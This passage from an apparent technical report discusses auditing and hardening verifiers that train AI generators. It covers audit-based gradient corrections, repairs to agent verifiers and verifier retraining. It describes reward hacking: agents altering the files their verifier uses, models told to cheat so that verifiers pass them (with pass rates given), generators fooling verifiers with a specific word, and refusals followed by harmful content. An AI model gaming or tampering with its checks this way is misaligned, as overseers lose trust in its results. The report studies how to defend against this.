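This low figure depends on the refusals being harmless. Finding no harm in fifteen refusals doesn't rule out a harm rate of 18% among all of them, and when WildGuard supplied the reward, some responses opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway. It would have been worth checking more refusals.

The choice of annotator can matter as much as the choice of sample. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, 33.3% were harmful according to at least one annotator, two and a half times the share that were harmful according to the final label.

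### Using audit labels during training

Audit labels can also change what the generator learns. Moya and colleagues designed a method called projected audit correction for training a generator with a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. The method needs true labels for at least some of the accepted answers.

Let $g$ be the change in the generator's weights that most quickly raises the share of answers the verifier passes. Ordinary training moves in this direction. Let $h$ be the change that most quickly raises the probability of the wrong answers found by the audit. Simply moving against $h$ can also make correct answers rarer, because all answers depend on the same weights. The method therefore first removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, and adds this correction to the ordinary update:

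$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g^\top h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. For a small step, the correction leaves the total share of accepted answers unchanged, so any probability it takes from accepted wrong answers goes to accepted correct ones.

For example, if a generator has only two weights, with $g = (3, 1)$ and $h = (1, 1)$, moving directly against $h$ lowers the probabilities of wrong and correct accepted answers by $2\lambda$ each. The projected correction, $\lambda(0.2, -0.6)$, lowers the probability of wrong accepted answers by only $0.4\lambda$ but raises that of correct ones by the same amount.

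If people audit a random quarter of accepted answers, each wrong answer they find counts four times. Training updates then go in the right direction on average, but a single update based on few audits can be far off.

Moya and colleagues prove that a strong enough correction makes accepted wrong answers rarer and correct ones more common. The proof assumes exact updates and audits that cover every accepted wrong answer the generator might give. This result describes one moment in training, but a second result limits the share of wrong answers over a longer period if the correction stays strong throughout. The proof also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Safety verifiers do raise false alarms, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to them directly.

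The method worked in small simulated decision problems and in the digit-replacement experiment described earlier. In that experiment, auditing every accepted answer made 97.2% of test answers correct, only two percentage points more than auditing a random quarter of them. In both cases, the researchers knew exactly which answers were correct.

People would have to supply the labels for harm. One of the Jev training runs produced about 30,700 responses to harmful prompts. If nearly all passed, auditing a quarter of them would take roughly 7,700 labels, or 128 hours of work at a minute each. Training would also have to wait for the labels, because the correction depends on what the current generator writes. A large developer could afford this, but the direction of the correction would be much less reliable if annotators disagreed as often as those in the Jev study.

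Switching to a perfect verifier occasionally is simpler, but it may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments. With a perfect check every ten steps, progress was delayed instead of levelling off, but preventing a collapse required a perfect check every two steps. Even then, the generator kept using the word that fooled the ordinary verifier.

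### Repairing verifiers for agents

An AI agent that works on files may be able to change the files its verifier relies on. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to prevent this and to repair other defects. The paper's verifiers check whether an agent has completed a computing task, not whether its output is harmful.

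The first step is to separate the workspaces. When the agent finishes, the system copies only the expected output files to a fresh workspace, where the verifier runs. One model then looks for ways to get credit without doing the task, and another repairs the verifier. They repeat this for up to 15 rounds. Each repair has to pass three checks:

1. A review must find that it doesn't weaken the tests or change the task.
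2. Stored legitimate solutions must still pass.
3. A model that hasn't seen the verifier must still be able to solve the task.

The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one making the repairs, did on 102 tasks. For the last two columns, the researchers told it to cheat, so those rates are much higher than a developer should expect in ordinary use.

| Verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Cheating attempts that passed | Same, when the agent could read the verifier's code |
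|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate workspace and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Same, but without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Without the three checks, the verifier was a little harder to cheat but rejected far more honest work. The stored solutions alone would not have prevented this. One repair passed all 11 stored solutions for its task but left out a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The fresh attempt revealed the mistake, and the repairing model corrected it.

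Later repairs helped less than early ones. When the agent could read the verifier's code, the first two rounds of repair cut the rate of successful cheating from 96.1% to 76.8%, and the remaining thirteen cut it only to 63.1%. Zeng and colleagues did not train models with the repaired verifiers, so it is unclear how much reward hacking the repairs would prevent.

The same checks make sense for a safety filter. A developer who repairs a filter because it missed a scam email should rerun it on both stored and newly written harmless outputs, such as fraud warnings and staff training material, because the repair may have replaced misses with false alarms.

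### When the policy or the verifier changes

A filter that takes its policy as input can apply a new policy immediately, as OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* points out, but the generator will still follow the old policy until it is retrained.

The effect of a policy change depends on whether it makes the policy stricter or looser. If the developer forbids sample scam emails even for staff training, the filter can enforce that the same day, though users will see more blocks until the generator is trained to offer something else. If the developer allows those samples, changing the filter may achieve nothing, because the generator still refuses to write them. OpenAI's practice of launching with strict policies and adjusting them later is therefore much easier when the extra strictness is in the filter.

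A new version of a verifier can make different decisions even if the policy stays the same. The two versions of Jev rarely disagreed, but a 1% disagreement rate would still change 10,000 verdicts in a million. They also had similar numbers of confident misses, but may have missed different responses.

Developers should also be careful about resetting the threshold after every update. Lee and colleagues' original rule would have lowered Jev's confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 for the new version because of one or two labelled examples. Responses with a harm probability between 0.07 and 0.14 would then have passed without a second check. Lee and colleagues kept the old threshold because the new version's confident verdicts were still 97.3% accurate.

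### Retraining a verifier on the generator's latest outputs

Even an unchanged verifier can become less accurate as the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. They recommend measuring the verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the generator's outputs at the start and end of training.

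Retraining the verifier on recent outputs can help for a while. In one experiment, retraining a judge on patterns that had fooled it cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a fresh search found new patterns that the retrained judges accepted about 9% to 31% of the time. One round of retraining isn't enough, because the generator adapts to the new verifier just as it did to the old one.

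Retraining a verifier often also makes progress harder to measure. If the share of flagged outputs falls from 4% to 2%, the generator may have improved or the new verifier may be less strict. Developers can find out which by running the old and new verifiers on the same stored outputs. These outputs should include harm that earlier versions missed, since a verifier trained mostly on recent outputs may stop recognising older kinds. Developers should leave the held-out verifier out of this retraining, because they can't use it to tell whether the generator has changed if both change at once.
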